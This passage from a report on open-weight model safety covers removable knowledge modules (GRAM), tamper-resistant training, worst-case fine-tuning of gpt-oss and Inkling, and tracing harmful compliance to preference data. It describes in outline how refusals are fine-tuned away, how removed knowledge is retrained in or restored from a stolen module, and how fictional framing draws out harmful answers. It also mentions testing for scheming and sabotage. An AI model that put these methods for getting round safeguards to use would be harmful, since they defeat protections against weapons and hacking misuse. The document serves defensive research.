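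| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are very close to those of filtering on every measure. Neither method brings performance on the removed topics near zero, because a model that can write children's stories can predict most words of a story about aliens without having been trained on one. The unlearning method trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text, and a little retraining almost completely reversed the effect.

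The second experiment used 800-million-parameter models and more realistic text. The general material was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. There were four removable categories of about 40 million tokens each: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on both the kept and removed subjects, and its general ability stayed near that of the ordinary model. GRAM needed the computation of one training run, while filtering needed five runs to produce the five versions compared.

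But adapters did about as well in this experiment, and they are simpler. The developer trains a model on text with the labelled dangerous material filtered out, freezes it, and then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, on each dangerous subject. For the two-version problem at the start of this section, the filtered model would be the public version and the same model with adapters would be the private one. GRAM's advantage is fairly narrow so far. It works better when labels are missing, and its modules combine well, whereas using several adapters at once made the model worse in every category. The team also suspects that adapters would fall behind if dangerous subjects made up more of the training data, since adapters have limited capacity.

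The team labelled text by its source, so a web page about influenza counted as general material and only specialist papers went to the virology module. The cybersecurity category consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while almost all ordinary code stayed in the core. Deleting the cybersecurity module removes much of what a model learned from those papers, but it probably leaves most of the skill at reading code and testing ideas that makes hacking hard to filter. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether practical hacking ability would fit in a module.

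### Attempts to train the knowledge back in

For the 800-million-parameter models, the simulated attacker had 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, and could go through them up to 200 times. The team kept the best result. GRAM, adapters and filtering all resisted the attack well, but the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost.

This is a small attack. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many tokens, 305 million, against the *Deep Ignorance* models. Roland and colleagues call their adversary limited, and expect even a filtered model to recover partly under a heavier attack.

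Shilov and colleagues provide better evidence on heavier attacks, although they used their own stricter method and a smaller model. They kept fine-tuning until the model was as good at biology as one that had never lost the knowledge. This took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million tokens for a model trained with a filter that removed only biology, and 13 million for one treated with an unlearning method. Removing a module can be about as hard to reverse as filtering, at least at that size.

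An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, as with filtered models. In a discussion of Roland and colleagues' work on the forum LessWrong, someone asked whether deletion still helps once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. They were told that deletion makes this harder because the model has to read a lot of virology first, and that developers can watch for such material if the model is closed, but not if it is open.

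### What the shared weights learn

Deleting a module removes only the knowledge stored in it. A commenter on Nardo's post worried that gradients passing back through the module would cause earlier layers to learn the same material. GRAM prevents this when it freezes the shared weights, but those weights can still learn from the 30% to 50% of dangerous batches on which it doesn't freeze them.

In the stories experiment, when the team never let the shared weights learn from the four topics (p = 0), the ratio on removed topics was 0.69 and rose to 0.78 after retraining. When they always did (p = 1), it was 0.89 and rose to 0.97, so deletion gave almost no protection against an attacker. Full separation also lowered general ability to 0.90 from 0.97, which may explain some of the lower score on removed topics. A developer that serves a closed model might reasonably accept some leakage to keep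 quality up, but a lower p seems better for an open release, which attackers can retrain as often as they like.

Dangerous knowledge can also enter a model through unlabelled text. To test this, the team removed the labels from half of all the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. With every removable subject deleted, GRAM's ratio on those subjects was 0.60, which reflects the same absorption effect. Filtering and adapters both scored 0.85 because they treated the unlabelled half as general text and learned from it. General ability was slightly lower with GRAM, at 0.96 against 0.99.

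Shilov and colleagues measured the leak directly in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

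These results depend on the kind of labelling errors. In the GRAM experiment, labels were missing at random and the training program could identify the unlabelled batches, so it could switch on every module for them. A classifier that confidently mislabels a dangerous document would put it in the general data. GRAM would then update the shared weights every time it trained on that document, but switch on the right module by chance in only about one batch in twenty. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question. A developer could reduce the problem by treating every document the classifier labels with low confidence as unlabelled.

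The comparison is also slightly unfair to filtering, because developers can filter more strictly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that even a poor classifier can be highly effective if the developer lowers its threshold, discards more harmless text and has enough computing power for pretraining. Modules may still waste less text, since they let the model keep using text that is hard to classify.

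### From five billion parameters to a trillion

The team trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and compared each with a model trained on data filtered to keep virology and drop the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. For both methods, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, so both fell further behind a model trained on everything.

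The ratios are relative, and Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Users may therefore be able to do more with the public version as models grow. Resistance to retraining also appeared to improve with size, but the attacker always had the same half a million tokens. That is more than a fifth of the training text on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The experiment shows that a fixed sample recovers less from a bigger model, but it does not measure what full recovery would require.

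The team trained each of the two largest models only once. At 5 billion parameters, it also changed how it combined gradients from several small batches, which made GRAM unexpectedly good at virology. The team attributes this to a setting it had not adjusted for the change.

Amazon's Ergo has 220 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. The GRAM models were also trained only to predict text, and the team does not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. It could plausibly weaken it, since Moonshot found hacking material in its reinforcement-learning tasks. If such tasks updated the shared weights, deleting a module afterwards would not remove what the model had learned from them. All the GRAM scores measure next-token prediction, and the team ran no question-answering tests like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model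 and is not sure it ever will.

### If someone steals a module

A developer using GRAM keeps the deleted modules for its vetted users, and someone may steal them. A developer that filters its only model avoids this risk because it has no dangerous version to steal. Roland and colleagues do not list theft as a limitation, but their results suggest that it would be serious. When they gradually raised a module's contribution from 0 to 1, the missing ability returned to the ordinary model's level, with no effect on general performance. Anyone with the public core and a stolen module could therefore restore the ability without training the model further.

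The modules are also small. In the 5-billion-parameter model, each has about 351 million parameters, or about 0.7 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format. If the core is public, a thief needs to steal only the module's file. If the developer had trained two separate models, the thief would have to copy the whole private one, which takes longer and is easier to notice. Adapters have the same weakness. The developer can limit the risk by running the full version only on its own machines, but then a laboratory that needs to self-host, perhaps because its data is confidential, cannot use it.

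### What others can check

Roland and colleagues published a paper and code, and trained their models on text from public sources. Their announcement does not link to any trained weights, so outsiders would have to retrain the models. This would take little compute for the stories experiment but a lot for the largest models. The machine-learning conference ICML lists *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* among its 2026 posters, with an abstract that uses an earlier name for the method. Conference reviewers assess a paper's argument and evidence but do not normally rerun its experiments.

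AE Studio (2026) has promoted the method as a way to make models "both open and safe", and Anthropic's chief executive cited it in a policy statement on open models. But no developer appears to have released an open model made this way, and no outside group seems to have repeated the GRAM experiments. The earlier papers on gradient routing give only limited independent support, because Alex Cloud is an author of all three.

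The closest outside evidence comes from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the company DatologyAI. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, plus 500 shared neurons that were always on. Switching off an article's neurons removed facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much as if they had retrained the model without it. In a second test, they removed the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood retraining that undid an ordinary unlearning method in fewer than ten steps. Their method lets every text update the shared neurons, so it supports the idea of removable knowledge but does not test GRAM's update rule.

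## Testing whether safeguards survive modification: gpt-oss and Inkling

A developer has to plan for data filtering or removable modules before pretraining begins. Once a model is finished, the developer can still train it to resist harmful fine-tuning, or assume that someone will get past its safeguards and measure how dangerous it would then be. The best-known attempt to train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning dates from 2024. OpenAI instead measured the danger of a modified model with gpt-oss in August 2025, as did Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, with Inkling in July 2026.

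### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training improves the model's behaviour as it stands, whatever may happen when someone trains it further. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the attack part of the training. Their objective, slightly simplified, is to find the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_safe(a(θ))] + λ₂ · L_useful(θ).

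Here a is a simulated attack, a short fine-tuning run drawn at random from a set the developer prepared, and a(θ) is the resulting model. L_safe is low when this attacked model still behaves safely, and E averages L_safe over the attacks. L_useful is low when the unattacked model still does its ordinary work well. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance to attack.

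In each round, the training program copies the model, attacks the copy, measures how much of the safeguard is left and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of an attack would take too much computation, so the program approximates this by calculating the gradient for the attacked copy and applying it to the original. The simulated attacks also have to be short, so the method depends on resistance to short, familiar attacks carrying over to long, unfamiliar ones.

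Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method to weapons-related knowledge and to refusals, and called it the first to withstand the attacks they tried. A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence and one other in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that durability is very easy to overestimate. Whether a safeguard seemed to hold could depend on details as small as the random seed, which affects the order of the training examples, or the format of the test questions. Defences that had passed their original tests failed after modest changes to an attack's settings. Qi and colleagues advised researchers to claim resistance only to the kinds of attacker they had tested.

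Since then, the measurements have improved more than the defences. Researchers usually test a model before and after an attack. *TAMPERTEST*, by Dahlgren and Muhamed, tracks safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning run and combines the results into one figure for comparing models, the tamper resistance integral. This is useful because two models may be equally unsafe at the end of a run even though one lost its safeguards after 20 steps and the other after 2,000. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks can defeat the defences. The most durable result so far, resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, came from filtering the data rather than from this kind of training.

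### OpenAI's attack on its own model

If developers can't rely on any safeguard in a finished model, they need to know what an attacker could do with the model after removing the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss, found no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities after removing safeguards. Meta, for example, generally gave no figures for such abilities in its Llama models.

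*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of earlier releases. Developers had reported how often their released models refused harmful requests, but a determined attacker would use a modified version. The team, all at OpenAI, ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss-120b before release, training it towards harm to see how dangerous other people could make it.

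OpenAI's hypothetical attacker has machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on a finished one. OpenAI simulated the attacker with the same in-house software that it uses for its own reasoning models, and few real attackers would have anything comparable.

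The company's rules for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, covered three areas at the time: biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The team tested only the first two, because gpt-oss was far from the danger level in self-improvement and further fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. Under the framework, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have had in creating known biological threats.

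OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute risk, is whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, is whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Marginal risk is the danger that the release adds to what people can already download.

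The team made one version that rarely refused, and found that its general ability was intact. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models of the time (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
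|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
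| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | Not compared |

### What the modified gpt-oss could do

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The released version scores zero on the long-answer test, which covers the stages of creating a biological weapon, because it declines every question. The modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

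The model did less well at practical troubleshooting. For one test, biologists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then introduced errors and described what went wrong. Twelve other experts took the test to provide a human baseline. Even with training aimed at this weakness, the model remained worse than the experts at debugging protocols. This matters because a novice with a good written explanation can still fail in the laboratory, and would then need someone who can explain why. However, the tests are only harmless substitutes for that situation, and nobody in the study tried laboratory work with the model's help.

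The hacking results hardly changed. The professional-level challenges are security competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text. The modified model did slightly better on these than the original, but within the margin of error. No model succeeded on any of the five simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and a web browser helped with only 4% of the tasks. Most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, gave up too soon or mishandled its tools, and it had already been trained extensively in such general skills. Three other methods of improving its performance added at most four percentage points each.

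An attacker can also try many times. The team fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional challenges at least once. That could be practical for a well-funded group searching public source code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

The study also contains the data-filtering finding that Casper and colleagues cite as a failure. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and also roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. To see the effect of the halving, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without it, and found gpt-oss no worse at biology. This doesn't really conflict with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every pretraining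 document that their blocklist flagged, because a model can still learn a lot from the remaining half of the text.

### The decision to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after robust fine-tuning. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, some open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may add slightly to the biological capability already available. They judge the marginal risk to be small and say their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

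The first result is less reassuring if o3 was close to the High threshold. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but by July 2025 it was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The modified gpt-oss was therefore about level with a model that was probably not far below the threshold. The margin was much larger in cybersecurity, where OpenAI thought all its models were well below High.

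Outsiders had a limited part in this. OpenAI did the training and most of the testing, and made the final decision. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four of the biology tests together with OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues also thank SecureBio for feedback on the study, along with the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

### Inkling and its two questions

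On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify and redistribute it. Two weeks later, the company explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which says that a release decision should depend on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it.

The first covers what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The second covers whether organisations can install security fixes early and catch attacks in progress, and whether defenders have good enough AI tools. A model that is too risky to publish now could become acceptable later as these defences improve. At each step, the company wants to choose the most open option the evidence supports.

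The main question for Inkling was whether publishing its weights would add material risk beyond existing open models, since Inkling was not at the frontier. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) shows that it scored below GLM-5.2, which was already public. Inkling scored 63.8% on the coding-agent test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2, and 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 40.1%.

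The tests had three parts. Internally, the company checked dangerous knowledge and its practical use, harmful requests of many other kinds, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless ones that looked similar. It gave four outside organisations early access:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and child safety |
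| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

The third part was a fine-tuning study that, like OpenAI's, was meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. According to the model card, the company used variants with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what existing open models already provided. It also found Inkling materially below the frontier on deception and sabotage.

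Inkling's outside testing was broader than OpenAI's, and Thinking Machines says which organisation examined what. But Inkling's model card gives no scores for weapons knowledge or hacking, with or without refusals, and doesn't state the budget for the simulated attack. Readers can see how close gpt-oss came to o3, but for Inkling they have to rely on the company's judgement of what counts as "material".

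The card's safety scores concern refusals. On FORTRESS, which tests how a model handles harmful requests written to get past its safeguards, Inkling scores 78.0%, about level with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 77.6%. The other open models listed range from 71.3% for GLM-5.2 down to 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inkling's score is good news for an ordinary business that uses the model as it is, but it describes only the unmodified model, a weakness that Wallace and colleagues criticized.

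Thinking Machines also admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased as role-play or indirect questions. It recommends putting filters such as Meta's Llama Guard around the model (OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a similar tool), but these help only if the person running the model chooses to use them.

In the longer term, Thinking Machines would like to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. It is particularly interested in whether changes to pretraining data or post-training could reduce abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, which it calls an active research question. *Deep Ignorance* and the removable modules from AE Studio and Anthropic have the same aim. None of these projects has yet shown that this can be done for hacking in a large, capable model.

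### Releasing in stages

A developer can close a hosted service if something goes wrong, so it makes sense to offer a model that way first. Thinking Machines lists monitored access to its own service, fine-tuning on its own machines and early access for vetted defenders as possible stages. It adds that developers have to move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn from a model soon goes out of date.

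The company had tried this on a small scale with Inkling-Small, a version with 276 billion parameters. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the company was previewing Inkling-Small and would release the weights after testing. The company released them on 30 July, with the same conclusion about material uplift as for the larger model.

Inkling-Small was in some ways more important to test than Inkling. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it scores slightly higher than Inkling on several tests of coding and agent work. In compressed form it runs on one Nvidia B300 processor, while Inkling needs four. If accessibility is part of the risk, as the company says, a model with similar abilities that needs a quarter as many processors deserves at least as much caution.

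Thinking Machines staged the release of its next generation more explicitly. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) announced a model that was at first available only with closed weights, through the company's fine-tuning service, Tinker. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

A week is enough for testers to find an obvious problem, and stopping a release then is far better than regretting it later. But a week is a short time to learn how the public uses a model, which Casper and colleagues see as one of the main benefits of staged release. Slow forms of misuse would hardly show up. An attacker who expects the weights in a week also has little reason to risk being noticed on a monitored service.

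Monitoring a fine-tuning service is also hard, because a customer's training data can weaken a model's safeguards without containing anything plainly harmful. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the resulting model. The agent caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. That would be a useful extra barrier for a closed model. If the developer plans to release the weights anyway, the 44% of adversarial jobs the agent misses matter less than what the developer learns from the ones it catches, such as which kinds of misuse people attempt.

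### How much a failed attack proves

A worst-case test can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The developer tries some of the possible methods for getting harmful abilities from the model, using a fixed amount of resources. Someone else with the same resources or more could do at least as well as the developer's best result, and how much better depends on how good the developer's methods were. Qi and colleagues found much the same problem with tests of tamper resistance.

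Wallace and colleagues accept this and list several ways they may have fallen short. Their datasets were fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, although other researchers had obtained better results by having one agent delegate work to others. They also did not pretrain the model further on the documents that had been filtered out, which could have added knowledge that their kind of training does not provide.

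The researchers answer that they tried harder than nearly any real attacker could, and that more effort had mostly stopped helping. Letting many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve the biology scores, and the extra methods for hacking added little. This is fairly persuasive for 2025. They assumed an attacker with a budget of over a million dollars, and someone with much more might prefer to train a different model.

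However, the tools around a model improve even though its weights stay the same. Many of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, and better software around the model could fix some of these without any training. This probably matters less in practice than it seems, because stronger open models are usually available by the time such software exists, and few attackers would choose the old one. The old test still becomes a poor guide to what an attacker can do, so each new model needs its own test.

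Thinking Machines' account is harder to assess in this respect. Fine-tuning studies with budgets of a thousand dollars and a million dollars could both end in "no material uplift", but only the second would provide much evidence about what a serious attacker could achieve.

### A comparison that moves

Both companies compared their models with existing open models. This reasoning is sound within limits, because if an attacker can already download GLM-5.2, withholding a weaker model prevents very little harm and deprives honest users of it.

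Judging each new model against existing open models can let risk build up, because every release raises the baseline for the next. The modified gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI considered the marginal risk small. If each of ten successive releases scored 4 points higher than the last, open models would improve by 40 points without any developer taking a large step. The baseline was already changing during OpenAI's study, as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests.

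The standard has also risen a great deal since Inkling's release. A developer preparing a model in December 2026 can compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. A new model slightly behind K3.1 Pro would not extend what open models can do, but it would be far better at hacking than most of what was available in the summer. If releasing K3.1 Pro turns out to have been a mistake, every later developer can use the comparison to justify repeating it.

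Wallace and colleagues make this objection themselves. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or beyond "without any clear step change improvements", so they say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by testing whether it could reach High at all. This is the more valuable half of the test because the threshold does not change when a competitor publishes a model. The team also thinks that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, including ones that prevent users from training a model for certain tasks. Tamper-resistant training is meant to do this, but it does not yet work well enough.

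The comparison was stricter than it looks in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the competitors. If it had fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 in the same way, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less.

Thinking Machines replies that staying behind the frontier is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. Its question about the ecosystem is meant to address absolute risk, because it concerns whether society can cope with the model rather than whether a similar one exists. But readiness is much harder to measure than performance on a test. One possible measure is how long users remain exposed after a security fix becomes public, which is the gap that GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits used. Without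 such a measure, a developer under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself that the ecosystem is ready.

Developers also use open models to help train other open models. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of Inkling's training. The models in the comparison therefore helped produce the model under test, and Inkling can help produce later ones. A study of what a model adds on the day of its release doesn't measure its contribution to later models.

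### What the two companies published

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss and a detailed paper with its test results. To avoid helping attackers, it withheld the modified models and described only in general terms how it made them. The tests in the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their scores differ slightly from those in the model card. Outside groups can attack the public weights, but they lack OpenAI's training software and some of its data, and none appears to have repeated the study on a similar budget.

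For Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines published the weights, the two model cards and its essay on release policy. FAR.AI and Apollo Research are well placed to judge the results in their areas, but the company gave them access and reported the overall conclusion itself. To confirm that conclusion independently, another laboratory would have to fine-tune a 975-billion-parameter model towards harm. This is expensive, and few institutions would want to do it without strong security. A government institute such as AISI or CAISI is probably the most realistic candidate.

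## Tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples: Ai2 and Goodfire

OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested finished models, so they could measure what a model would do but not which part of its training was responsible. Identifying the cause requires the training data, which Ai2, unlike most developers, publishes for its Olmo models. In 2026 Goodfire used this data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

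### What comes with an Olmo model

Olmo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. According to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, the base model goes through general pretraining, then mid-training on more targeted data, then a phase that lets it handle more text at once. Post-training then starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning.

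Ai2 releases the data and recipes for these stages, its test suite OLMES, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a researcher suspects that preference training made Olmo less safe, she can compare checkpoints from before and after that stage. She can then change the data, repeat only that stage and see whether the problem goes away. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 that his team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed to a particular effect".

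### How preference training goes wrong

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Ai2's preference dataset for Olmo 3, part of a collection called Dolci, has 259,922 pairs. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt x with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

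−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it assigned before preference training. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

This formula doesn't specify why the chosen answer is better. If chosen answers tend to contain more bold type, the model learns to use more bold type. People also don't check every pair. For the older OLMo 2, GPT-4o graded answers from 20 models, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also paired a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, an approach that RLHF Book's *From research to practice* illustrates. If the weaker model refuses a dangerous request and the stronger one complies, training on that pair teaches the model to comply.

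### Predicting a change from the data

Goodfire calls its method predictive data debugging. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, had a model read the preference data before training on it, and recorded which concepts its activations represented more strongly for the chosen answers than for the rejected ones. The main version works as follows:

1. The team trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's activations down into about 65,000 features, of which only about 128 are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as religious scripture or the wording of a refusal.
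2. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so a program groups those that tend to occur together. This gives 814 feature clusters.
3. The program sorts the answer pairs into 512 data clusters by the concepts in either answer. It ignores which answer was chosen, because otherwise the next step would be circular.
4. For pair i and feature cluster m, it calculates a score uᵢₘ between −1 and 1, which is positive if more of the cluster's features appear in the chosen answer.
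5. For each data cluster k, it calculates Δₖₘ = (mean of uᵢₘ inside k) − (mean of uᵢₘ outside k). The subtraction removes general differences, such as chosen answers being longer everywhere.
6. It repeats the calculation on two halves of the data and keeps the results that have the same sign in both. A language model labels the clusters, and a person reads the examples.

If Δ for the refusal features is strongly negative in a cluster of dangerous requests presented as fiction, the method predicts that the model will refuse such requests less often after training. Another version of the method groups the prompts by subject first, which helps distinguish pairs that discourage refusing dangerous requests from pairs that discourage refusing ordinary ones.

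To test the predictions, the team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's Dolci data and compared its answers before and after DPO. The main version had an R² of 0.9, meaning it accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed. The version that starts from prompts reached 0.58, partly because its clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data. Broad changes are therefore easier to predict than rare ones. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the 0.9 doesn't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

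*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a similar result for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct using a different method. They used only the preference data to predict how the model's values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.741. They also found that safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during DPO.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted a fault by rewriting about 5% of the training data so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its responses on one set of tests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the method found the fault and that the team could remove its effects. This was a fairly easy test, because "goblin" is a distinctive word.

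### One behaviour from symptom to repair

The clearest figures for a complete repair come from an earlier, related method, described in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). Aranguri, who works at Goodfire, also co-wrote the later paper. Xiao and Aranguri used a sample of real user prompts to compare OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training. They found a group of harmful requests that the model refused before this training and answered after it. Many of these requests included a harmless extra instruction, such as how to format the answer.

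They then tested 120 requests of this kind, 100 times each. The earlier checkpoint almost never complied, while the later one complied 7.63% of the time. The later checkpoint still refused nearly all requests without the extra instruction, so a standard safety test would probably miss the problem.

To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 other prompts that set off the behaviour. For each prompt, they had the earlier checkpoint read a harmful answer and a harmless one, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless answer from those for the harmful one. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. They then calculated a similar difference for each of the 378,341 preference pairs, chosen answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied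 with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the preference training after either removing 30,000 of the pairs or switching the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Harmful answers | Maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Safe requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
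| Before preference training | Near 0 | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| After preference training | 7.63 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs removed | 2.86 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs switched | 1.66 | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Removing about 8% of the data prevented more than half of the harmful answers and kept the full gain in maths. Switching the preferred and rejected answers instead prevented more harmful answers but lost about four of the 19 points gained in maths. Some of the effect of switching may come from weakening preference training in general, because switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the harmful rate, to 4.96%.

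A simpler method is to have a language model rate the toxicity of the answers. When the researchers removed the 3,000 worst pairs by this rating, the harmful rate fell to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for the activation method. The activation method did better only when they removed more data. Its main advantage is cost, at about $30 to rank the whole dataset compared with $500 for the language model. Small differences between the methods don't mean much, since removing random pairs gave harmful rates from 6.67% to 8.18%.

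Some of the 20 models that wrote the answers contributed far more than their share of the top-ranked pairs. The most successful ranking method identified the four worst contributors, and removing every pair from them reduced the harmful rate to 1.17% without lowering the maths score. A developer could therefore avoid much of the problem by checking which models it collects answers from.

### The same problem in Olmo 3

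Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training also weakened the safeguards of two Olmo 3 models and two Llama models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The preference data came from an older Ai2 dataset for the largest model and from Dolci for the others. In the examples that Goodfire traced, the request often used a fictional setting to justify a dangerous question, and the chosen answer complied. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so the task was to restore only the refusals of harmful requests.

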